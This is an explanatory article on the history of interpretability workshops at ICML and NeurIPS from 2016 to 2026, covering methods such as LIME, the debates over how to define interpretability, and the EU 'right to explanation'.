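# Interpretability workshops at ICML and NeurIPS, 2016–2026: from human interpretability to mechanistic interpretability

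## Interpretability research and how conference workshops work

Interpretability is the study of how to make a machine-learning model, or its outputs, understandable to people. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote, so even its makers may not know how it reaches a given answer. In the tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) saw "little consensus" among researchers on what interpretability covers or how to measure it.

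Since 2016, much of the discussion of interpretability has taken place at workshops attached to two large conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018). Most of these workshops last one day. The early workshops dealt largely with predictions that doctors, judges and other users had to act on. The most visible ones since 2024 have dealt with the internals of neural networks, mainly language models.

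### A readable model and an opaque one

Take a bank that wants a program to decide on loan applications. It could use a short rule list:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt payments take less than a third of the applicant's income, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

Under the third rule, the bank refuses an applicant who has a clean record but spends 40% of income on debt. A loan officer can see why and tell the applicant what would change the outcome. A regulator could object to a rule before the bank turned anyone down.

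The bank could instead train a neural network on the records of past borrowers. Suppose the bank describes each applicant with 20 numbers, such as income, debts and missed payments. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies those numbers by its own 20 weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The units in the second layer do the same with the first layer's results, and a final unit combines the second layer's results into a score. With 100 units in each of the two layers, the network has 12,301 weights and constants. Training adjusts them until the scores fit the past records.

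The bank can print out all 12,301 numbers. But a refusal depends on thousands of them at once, and usually no single one corresponds to a reason such as "too much debt", so the printout doesn't help the loan officer. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box, because people can inspect every step of the computation and still not follow it. Large language models have billions of such numbers.

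Banks and hospitals consider such models anyway because they often predict better. The organizers of ICML's 2017 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* acknowledged in their abstract that deep networks are accurate, but objected that the networks' "black-box nature offers little comfort to decision makers".

One response is to use only inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to read. The rule list above is one example. Another is an additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each input and sums them, so the bank could plot how the score changes with income alone.

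A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is made after training, for a model that nobody can read directly. The bank might keep its network and fit a small rule list to the network's decisions on similar applicants, or search for the smallest change in an applicant's finances that would turn a refusal into an approval. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can describe the model incorrectly. The organizers of the Interpretable AI Workshop (2024) still considered it an open question when to prefer one approach over the other.

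A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation that marks the parts of an input, often the pixels of an image, that most affected the output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map might highlight the ears and muzzle. The organizers of *XXAI*, a 2020 ICML workshop, counted such heatmaps among the successes of explainable AI (XAI). That term overlaps with "interpretability" and refers to research on explaining model outputs. One of the workshop's speakers, Montavon (2020), extended the approach in *XAI Beyond Classifiers* to models that cluster data or flag anomalies.

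Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the abstract for a 2024 ICML workshop, Barez, Chan and colleagues defined it as reverse-engineering trained networks "to understand their learned algorithms and internal structure". In the bank's network, a researcher might look for units that jointly compute something like the ratio of debt to income, then change their values and check whether the decisions shift as expected.

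### How a workshop comes about

ICML meets in the summer, supported by the International Machine Learning Society. Talking Machines' *ICML 2018* (2018) called it the leading international conference in machine learning. NeurIPS meets in December and also covers computational neuroscience, according to Flow Machines' *FlowMachines @NIPS 2016* (2016). In the main track of either conference, researchers submit full-length papers, referees assess them, and the accepted ones are published in the permanent proceedings.

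Researchers outside the conference committee run the workshops, which usually follow the main conference. A team submits a proposal, and the conference's workshop chairs decide whether to accept it. For its 2026 meeting, ICML (2026) asked for a two-page proposal giving the topic, a rough timetable, a list of speakers and the history of any earlier editions. Each accepted team received a room, microphones, poster tape and five free registrations, but no travel money for speakers. The team then had to publish its own call for papers (a public notice that states the workshop's subject and invites submissions), recruit reviewers and run the day.

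Organizing teams vary considerably in size. Three people organized the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), according to ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016). Eleven people, including Srinivas and Moshkovitz, organized the NeurIPS 2024 workshop *Interpretable AI*. Both conferences now limit teams to eight people.

Workshop papers are short. WHI's organizers expected four pages in 2018 and allowed six, and the 2024 mechanistic workshop offered a four-page and an eight-page limit. Papers are reviewed, but quickly. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (2026), told organizers to plan for three reviews of each paper, but the suggested timetable left one month between submission and decision, and ICML's left three weeks. The standard also differs from the main track's, since workshops are meant to attract unfinished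 work. The 2026 mechanistic workshop at ICML welcomed papers "at any stage", including ones that the main conference had already accepted (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), whereas NeurIPS does not want published conference papers at its workshops.

Most workshop papers are non-archival, meaning that they do not appear in official proceedings and authors can usually submit a fuller version elsewhere. Zamzmi and colleagues made this the rule for every NeurIPS workshop in 2026. Earlier organizers had more choice. The organizers of the 2017 NeurIPS workshop *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* planned a Springer book of selected papers. The XXAI workshop also led to a book, whose *Preface* (2022) appeared two years after the meeting. It took less work to post an index page on the preprint server arXiv with links to the papers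 there. WHI's organizers called their index page the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), though it was not part of ICML's own proceedings.

NIPS also used to hold symposia. Its call for proposals described a symposium as a set of talks on one broad theme, suited to the main conference's audience, and a workshop as covering a more precise topic for a medium-sized audience (NIPS, 2017). The 2017 symposia ran from 3 p.m. on Thursday into the evening, before two days of workshops. One was on interpretable machine learning, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) collects its papers. The next year, NIPS dropped symposia and told people planning one to propose a one-day workshop instead (NIPS, 2018).

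### Competition for slots

ICML received 247 workshop proposals for 2026, up from about 150 for 2025, and accepted 44, a little under 18%. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) explains how the two workshop chairs made the whole selection themselves, without outside reviewers. One of them read each proposal and removed any with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable schedule or organizers without clear roles. That left about 70, all of which the chairs thought would have made great workshops. They grouped these by topic, compared them side by side, reread them and settled the list over several video calls. They admitted that these last decisions reflected their "personal taste as scientists".

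They also had to choose between repeating a team's workshop and accepting a new team's workshop on the same topic, and reported that "answers varied on a case-by-case basis", though ICML had advised in its call for proposals that a first or perhaps second edition stood a better chance than a long-running series. The 2026 mechanistic workshop was accepted as a third edition, although it was only the second at ICML.

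NeurIPS received 477 workshop proposals for 2026, 454 of them valid, and accepted 102 across three host cities (NeurIPS, 2026). The organizers recruited 353 reviewers and assigned at least two to each proposal. Zamzmi and colleagues wrote that belonging to a workshop series "neither helps nor hinders" a proposal, though they encouraged returning teams to show what they had changed.

Whether a workshop is accepted depends on much besides the importance of its subject. Under the scoring scheme that NIPS published in 2018, a perfect proposal earned 34 points, and only 9 were for the topic's fit, promise and novelty. The speakers could add up to 5 points and the diversity of the people involved another 5, while a team suspected of self-promotion could lose up to 4. A workshop's title is also a poor guide to its organizers' motives. ICML gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to set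 a proposal apart, which gives organizers who care about safety a reason to leave the word out of their title.

### The main meetings, 2016–2026

| Date | Meeting | Conference | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2016 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (1st WHI) | ICML | Interpretable models, post-hoc explanation, visual analytics |
| 9 December 2016 | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | NIPS | Structure and predictions of complex models |
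| 2017 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (2nd WHI) | ICML | Models for high-stakes decisions |
| 7 December 2017 | Interpretable Machine Learning (symposium) | NIPS | Broad survey, with a debate |
| December 2017 | Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning | NIPS | Uses of explanations of deep networks |
| 14 July 2018 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (3rd WHI) | ICML | Interpretable models and tests of explanations |
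| 14 June 2019 | Human In the Loop Learning (includes the 4th WHI) | ICML | Interactive and interpretable systems |
| 17 July 2020 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (5th WHI) | ICML | Interpretable models, links to reasoning and planning |
| 18 July 2020 | XXAI | ICML | Explanations beyond classifiers and heatmaps |
| 2021 | Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI | ICML | Theory and limits of XAI |
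| 27 July 2024 | Mechanistic Interpretability (1st) | ICML | Reverse-engineering trained networks |
| 15 December 2024 | Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future | NeurIPS | Interpretable models and post-hoc methods |
| December 2024 | Foundation Model Interventions (MINT) | NeurIPS | Changing weights or activations |
| 2025 | Actionable Interpretability | ICML | Using findings to improve models |
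| 7 December 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability (2nd) | NeurIPS | Internal workings of networks |
| July 2026 | Mechanistic Interpretability (3rd) | ICML | Pragmatic against ambitious approaches |
| 11–13 December 2026 (planned) | Four workshops, named below | NeurIPS | Rigour, discovery, science, agents |

The WHI series is easy to miscount because WHI was part of joint events in 2018 and 2019. Weller, Xiang and colleagues, in *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, numbered their 2020 meeting the fifth. *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the WHI team joined with a workshop on interactive data analysis in 2019. Interpretability had an hour of contributed talks that afternoon, followed by a discussion of a California bill on pretrial release and detention. The 2018 edition is hard to find because ICML shared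 its Stockholm site with IJCAI, a general AI conference, and the IJCAI (2018) programme lists WHI as one of four workshops in a joint event on fairness and explanation.

Four interpretability workshops will meet at NeurIPS 2026. Interpretability as a Science, XAI4Science, and Interpreting Agent Behavior will be in Sydney, and Interpretability for Discovery will be in Atlanta. None has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, but this is weak evidence of waning interest because the mechanistic interpretability workshop met at ICML five months earlier and NeurIPS does not publish rejected proposals.

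Workshops are good evidence of what their organizers wanted to discuss, whom they invited and what reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence of a field's size. Barez and colleagues' workshop accepted 93 papers, according to ICML (2024), and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the 2025 edition. Both figures come from organizers, and neither separates growth in interpretability from the general growth of machine-learning conferences.

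A line of research can begin before its first workshop. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced the first mechanistic workshop, called it a "lagging indicator" of academic legitimacy, meaning that recognition followed the research. The table is blank for 2022 and 2023, but interpretability researchers may still have met in those years, since interpretability papers also appear in the main tracks and at other conferences. The longest-running workshop series, BlackboxNLP, covers the interpretation of language-processing models and is held outside ICML and NeurIPS. BlackboxNLP (2026) announced its ninth edition for EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in Budapest.

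## The first human-interpretability workshops, 2016

The first WHI met in New York on 23 June 2016. To explain the timing, its organizers wrote in the workshop listing of ICML (2016) that advances in large-scale optimization and Bayesian inference had made black-box models such as deep networks possible, and that researchers were starting to use the same advances to build interpretable models. In a longer announcement of the 2017 workshop, posted on the ICML website, the organizers said they had in mind doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding prison sentences and executives deciding whether to buy another company.

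Some of the 24 papers in the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* present models that people can read, others explain opaque models, and one critiques the word "interpretability."

### Rules, trees, plots and attention maps

In *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2016) worked on models that are readable from the start. Their rules have the form "yes if A and B both hold, or if C and D both hold". To diagnose Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, their method learned a rule that predicts the disease if a measure called the fractal scaling exponent exceeds −6.7, or if four other measures, including the highest and lowest pitch of the voice, all fall below set limits.

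To find such a rule, the algorithm minimizes the sum of two quantities. One is the number of conditions it would have to add or remove to get each training example right. The other is the number of conditions in the rule, multiplied by a constant that sets how much brevity matters. Checking every combination of conditions would take too long, so the algorithm improves one clause at a time and allows conditions to be fractionally included in the rule while it searches.

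On a set of telescope data, one version of the method had an error rate of 17.0% with about 22 features. C5.0, a standard decision-tree program, had an error rate of 14.1% but used about 367 features. On the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, the method chose a rule with no features, which gives every patient the same answer. Its error rate was 28.6%, compared with 30.5% for C5.0. Su and colleagues measured interpretability by counting features, so a rule with none gets the best possible score. They did not test whether doctors could use any of the rules.

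Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, instead kept an accurate model, a tree ensemble, and built a simpler one to describe it. A tree ensemble adds up the predictions of many decision trees, and so divides the possible inputs into many regions, each with its own prediction. In a test on artificial data, they replaced 744 regions with four, and the error rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. In a second test, they used data on 768 buildings to predict heating load from features such as wall area. Four regions again replaced more than a hundred, but the error rose from 0.22 to 20.19.

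Hara and Hayashi found the four heating rules intuitive and inferred that the ensemble had also learned something intuitive. This inference is weak because the rules' error is about ninety times the ensemble's. Their comparison with an ordinary decision tree, which scored 168.19, is also doubtful. The tree's printed rules split the relative compactness feature at 624.75, whereas the other rules split it at 0.75, so a labelling mistake may account for some of the gap.

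*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) presents Prospector, a tool that draws partial dependence curves to show how a model's output responds to its inputs, without examining the model's internals. To draw the curve for blood glucose, Prospector sets every patient's glucose to the same value, averages the model's risk predictions, and repeats this for the next value. In one medical model, the analysts expected risk to rise with glucose, but the curve dipped at the average reading. The dip appeared because someone had filled in missing readings with the average, so most patients with that value had no measurement.

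An accuracy score alone would not have revealed this fault. Krause and colleagues suggested that the choice between accuracy and interpretability "may actually be a false dichotomy", though they called their evidence anecdotal. They also thought that some models, such as chess programs, need no interpretation.

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) compared the image regions that people and neural networks use to answer questions about photographs. The networks have an attention mechanism, which gives some regions of the image more weight than others. To find the regions people use, Das and colleagues showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to rub the picture with the mouse to sharpen the regions needed to answer the question. A second group, who saw only the partly sharpened pictures, answered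 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals, so the workers had sharpened roughly the right places.

Das and colleagues reduced each map of human or network attention to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells and correlated the rankings:

| Compared with human attention maps | All maps | Maps without a centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Best question-answering network | 0.26 | 0.11 |
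| Model of where people look when given no question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Other people | 0.62 | not reported |

In the first column, a model that ignores the question matched people better than the network did, but people tend to look at the centre of a picture, and that model strongly favours the centre. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that shared this bias, the network matched people better than the question-free model did, although its agreement with them was still slight. This disagreement is not necessarily a fault. As Das and colleagues pointed out, any region that includes the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so two maps can differ and both be adequate.

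Researchers who wanted to look further inside networks could go to ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning*, held the same day. Its organizers asked for work on visualizing activations (the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input) and on finding which parts of a network were responsible for an output. Christopher Olah, later a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, was one of the invited speakers.

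### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that restricting people to readable models was often too limiting. They reasoned that no short rule list can judge the sentiment of sentences accurately, because the vocabulary alone is too large. They also noted that readers differ, citing one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. If the explanation is separate from the model, a company can adjust it to the reader and replace the model without retraining staff to read a new kind of explanation.

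Their own method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which they had introduced a few months earlier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Local" means that LIME explains one prediction at a time, and "model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. One of their examples is the sentence "This is not bad." Suppose that a network gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive (all the numbers in this example are invented). LIME would proceed as follows:

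1. Perturb the input. LIME makes variants of the sentence by deleting words. To keep the example small, it deletes only "not" and "bad", which gives four versions including the original.
2. Query the model. The network scores each version.
3. Weight the versions by closeness. The original gets a weight of 1, and each deleted word halves the weight.
4. Fit a simple model. LIME looks for a constant plus one number for each word that together come closest to the network's scores, with close versions counting for more.

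| Version | Network's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| This is not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| This is bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| This is | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The best fit is 0.1, plus 0.5 if "not" is present, plus 0.2 if "bad" is present. The user would see a bar chart with "not" at +0.5 and "bad" at +0.2.

In general, LIME's explanation of an input x is

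ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

In this formula, f is the model to explain, G is the set of simple models that LIME may use, and g is one of them. π_x measures how close each variant is to x. L measures how badly g matches f on the variants, giving closer ones more weight, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total smallest, and ξ(x) is that g. According to *MeLIME* (2020), which proposes a modified version of LIME, the original software computes L by squaring the differences between f and g, uses a bell-shaped curve for closeness, and uses Ω to cap the number of features.

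In the example, L = 1 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.09. If Ω allowed only one word, LIME would keep "not" and L would rise to 0.11, so the shorter explanation would be slightly less faithful.

The example also shows how LIME can mislead. "Bad" gets a positive number because deleting it from the full sentence lowers the network's score. But adding "bad" to "This is" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, so a user who concludes that the network treats "bad" as praise will be wrong about most sentences. The effect of each word depends on the other, and a model that only adds up separate contributions can't represent that. Ribeiro and colleagues got the same pattern from a real network, with positive weights on both words.

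The result also depends on how LIME defines closeness. If all four versions counted equally, the number for "bad" would fall from +0.2 to +0.05, and the network's scores don't determine which weighting is right. Some versions, such as "This is", are fragments that may never have appeared in the network's training data, so its scores for them may mean little.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that explanations of different predictions can be inconsistent, because a flexible model may use the same feature in different ways. This makes it hard to understand the whole model from explanations of single predictions.

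There was nonetheless some evidence that LIME helps people. In the experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts used the explanations to pick which of two classifiers would generalize better, and to improve a poor text classifier by choosing better features. Because these experiments tested how well people compare and repair models, they provide less evidence about whether a patient or a loan applicant could rely on the explanation of a single decision.

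By December the same researchers had proposed a partial remedy in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). They conceded that with a linear explanation "it is not clear whether we can apply the insights" to other cases, and proposed if-then rules called anchors. For the sentence above, an anchor might be "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the prediction is positive". This rule makes clear which sentences it covers, so it doesn't mislead readers about "This is bad."

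### The NIPS workshop in Barcelona

Ribeiro and colleagues presented anchors at Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, a NIPS workshop held in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Its organizers were more interested in what people could learn from a model than in whether a decision maker would accept its predictions. In the 2016 NIPS workshop book, they wrote that complex models succeed by learning features that are hard to design by hand, so interpreting those features could yield new knowledge about the data. They gave the example of a model that forecasts crime. By understanding the structure it had learned, researchers might find out what drives crime and help governments design better policy.

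Rich Caruana spoke about additive models for hospitals. In a study of pneumonia risk, such a model had revealed surprising patterns in the data. Patterns of this kind had previously kept complex models out of use, but researchers could remove them from the additive model because each feature's contribution was separate. Maya Gupta described building common sense into a model from the start, for example by requiring that a house's predicted price never fall as its size increases, all else being equal. Finale Doshi-Velez complained that the demand for interpretability was as vague as asking for "good predictions", and proposed breaking it into concrete, testable goals.

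Nuit Blanche's *#NIPS2016* (2016) collects the abstracts of the papers, several of which introduced methods that became standard. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee won one of the two best-paper awards for work that led to SHAP, now a common way of explaining predictions. They noticed that several existing methods split a prediction into one contribution per feature, and showed that only one way of doing this satisfies a set of desirable properties. Another paper presented Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps by measuring how sensitive the score for a label, such as "dog", is to a network's internal features. Grad-CAM was evaluated partly by its ability "to inspire trust in humans". This measure is risky because a persuasive picture can also inspire trust in a model that is wrong.

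Other papers dealt with particular uses. One team applied LIME to a model that classifies fuel compounds and overlaid the explanations on drawings of the molecules, so chemists could check them against their intuition. Another built a method for finding subgroups of people whose risk a classifier systematically over- or underestimates.

### A "right to explanation"

*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) had the widest influence outside machine learning of any WHI paper. It claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Parliament had adopted in April 2016, two months before the workshop, would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. The law was to take effect in 2018, and companies that broke it faced fines of up to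 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

Their argument drew on Article 22, which bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person consents. Even when a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The argument also drew on Articles 13 and 14, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman reasoned that this information must at least cover how the inputs relate to the prediction, such as whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant.

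They also used a simulation to argue for such explanations. White and non-white loan applicants had the same 95% chance of repaying, and a cautious algorithm lent only when it was statistically confident that an applicant's chance exceeded 90%. When non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the data, the algorithm rejected them all because it had too few records to be confident about them. Deleting sensitive variables from the data does not address this problem.

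The weak point in Goodman and Flaxman's legal argument is that none of the binding articles they relied on contains the words "right to explanation". The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which they noted is not law. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) denies that the GDPR contains any legally binding right to explanation, and recommends telling people what would have to change for them to get a different decision. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) summarizes further objections from another group at Oxford, where Goodman and Flaxman also worked: people would have to demonstrate significant consequences, could ask only after the decision, and would have to opt out explicitly.

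Other lawyers disagreed with the critics. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé found in the GDPR a right to explanation, or "legibility". The same article raises a practical problem with the word "solely" in Article 22, which a bank might escape if an employee makes the final decision while relying heavily on a score. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Edwards and Veale asked whether a right to better decisions might serve people better.

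In February 2025 the EU's highest court took largely the same view as Goodman and Flaxman. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached, clear enough for the customer to understand and challenge it. The court relied on Article 15, which gives people access to data about themselves and repeats the phrase "meaningful information".

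The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 86 of the act covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The organization using the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, which removes one of the old objections. But Article 86 applies only to listed uses, so there is still no right to an explanation of every algorithmic decision.

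It is also uncertain whether a method like LIME could satisfy the court. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a summary of the 2025 rulings, reports that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" and show which personal data it used and how. If the company considers this a trade secret, it must give the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. LIME describes a simple stand-in for the model that scored the customer, and the stand-in can be wrong about that model. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned in their WHI paper that using a black box might be unacceptable or even illegal where the law demands exact explanations.

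## What interpretability means: the disputes of 2016–2019

The rule lists, curves and attention maps at the first WHI all counted as interpretable, but in different senses. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper for the same workshop, that many researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. He reviewed the literature and concluded that the word had no agreed definition, written or unwritten, and covered several distinct ideas.

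### Lipton on motives and linear models

Researchers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers. If people see a good score and still ask for an interpretation, Lipton reasoned, they must want something that the score leaves out. Lipton found five such wants in the literature:

- Trust. If this means confidence that the model is accurate, a good score should be enough. But it can also mean being comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong.
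- Causality. Researchers hope that the associations in a model will suggest causes they can test by experiment.
- Transferability. A model may fail when conditions change. One model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on it to decide who needed urgent care would withdraw the treatment that had lowered the risk.
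- Informativeness. Users may want more than a bare answer, like a PhD student whose advisor names a conference and gives no reasons.
- Fairness. An accuracy score gives little assurance that a model for predicting reoffending doesn't discriminate by race.

Asking for interpretability does not always show that someone wants the things on the list, since some people may ask because they distrust anything new. Lipton warned against giving up predictive power as "a concession to institutional biases against new methods". Interpretation also cannot satisfy every want on the list. A doctor can spot the asthma problem by reading the pneumonia model, but nobody can establish a cause just by reading a model.

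Lipton then separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can be useful without describing how it works. A model can be transparent in three ways. It is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always reaches the same solution.

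People are not transparent in any of these ways, yet they explain themselves after the fact. Lipton took this as a reason to value post-hoc explanations but also to be wary of them, since admissions officers who cite "leadership" may be disguising racial discrimination. Lipton acknowledged that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is blurred. Mechanistic interpretability later fit both categories, because its researchers study a network after training but want to know how it works.

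The most provocative claim was that linear models are not automatically more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For the bank with 20 facts about each applicant, the linear model uses 21 numbers, while the neural network uses 12,301. But with many thousands of inputs, nobody could simulate the linear model either, and a compact network might be easier to follow.

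The weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on which other variables the model includes. The invented figures below show how this happens when older people are both more vulnerable and more often vaccinated.

| Group | Flu among vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older people | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
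| 1,000 younger people | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Everyone | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination status adds 3 percentage points to the predicted risk of people who had the vaccine. If age group is also an input, the model subtracts 7.5 points for vaccination. Anyone can do the arithmetic of either model, but a reader who took the first weight for the vaccine's effect would wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises risk.

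That reader would be describing the model correctly, since it does add 3 points, but would be wrong about vaccines. The example is a good argument against inferring causes from a linear model, but a much weaker one against using such a model to tell applicants why the bank refused them. Lipton also argued that linear models often match deep networks only after researchers have reworked the inputs into something hard to understand, and cited a case from clinical records. A linear model with 20 plainly named inputs is still easier to read than a deep network.

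### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a person "in understandable terms". The definition doesn't specify what counts as understandable, and they proposed to settle that by experiment. They complained that researchers relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", which gives no way to tell whether one interpretable model is better than another.

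In "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write down everything that fairness requires. An objective can also omit something important, as when a clinical program chooses the best drug for lowering cholesterol without considering whether patients will take it. They distinguished incompleteness from uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as a tracking system's uncertainty about a missile's location.

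Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that a system doesn't need to be interpretable if its errors matter little or if it has proved itself in use. Their examples included postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance is awkward for their theory, because engineers can't test it in every possible situation. People accept it because of its record, which suggests that a long enough record can substitute for an explanation even when the specification is incomplete.

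Their lasting contribution was a scheme with three levels of evaluation. Suppose the bank fits a short rule list to its network's decisions and wants to know whether the list is a good explanation.

| Level | Who takes part | How to test the rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task | Loan officers review real applications with or without the list, and researchers count how many of the network's mistakes they catch |
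| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Volunteers read the list and predict the network's decisions on invented applicants |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers count the rules, and fewer is better |

The first test is the most expensive and the most convincing. Doshi-Velez and Kim added that researchers should check how much an explanation written by a person would help. In the second test, an answer is right if it matches the network's decision, even when that decision is wrong. Researchers could also ask the volunteers what an applicant would have to change to get the loan. The third test makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shorter lists better.

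Su and colleagues' feature counts at the first WHI belong on the third level. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the creators of LIME, as a good example of the second level.

The scheme is useful only if results from the simpler evaluations predict results on real tasks, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed this as an open problem. They suggested building a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance in each cell. An algorithm could then look for hidden factors that make tasks alike, such as how much time the user has, but every cell would require a real experiment. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) still described the idea as a hypothesis, and proposed asking about the factors directly before designing an algorithm.

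Some evidence soon emerged that researchers' guesses about users can be wrong. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), doctors rated linear approximations of a neural network as the least useful kind of evidence about it. Computer scientists had expected these approximations to affect doctors' confidence about as much as decision trees would. The finding is preliminary, but LIME produces this kind of explanation.

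### A formal definition at WHI 2017

Kim was also one of four organizers of the second WHI, in Sydney on 10 August 2017. Their call listed "quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability" first among its topics. Tony Jebara, Pang Wei Koh and David Sontag gave the invited talks, according to the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017). ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists Jebara, Kim, Bernhard Schölkopf and Kush Varshney as panelists and Adrian Weller as moderator. Most of the nine papers in the proceedings presented methods or data, such as a way to divide a tree ensemble's prediction among its inputs.

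Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, took up the organizers' first topic. They wanted a definition that didn't depend on how human minds work, so they defined interpretability relative to a "target model", which could be a person, a linear model or something else. A procedure gives the target some information I, and it is δ-interpretable if

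error of the target with I ≤ δ × error of the target without I

A lower δ means a more interpretable procedure. In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' examples, the target was a simple linear model for predicting medical costs, with an average error of 103.64% of the mean cost. Adding 19 groups of diagnoses chosen by another team's procedure reduced the error to 95.83%, so δ was about 0.925 (95.83 / 103.64). In another example, the target was an engineer at a semiconductor factory. They showed the engineer a list of at most four rules, which led the engineer to a fault in the gas flows. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the error fell from 20% to 19% and δ was 0.95.

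A second number, γ, compares how much worse the target does on altered inputs with and without the information. A technique for hardening neural networks against attack had a γ of 0.8, an improvement, but a δ of 1.27 because it made the network less accurate.

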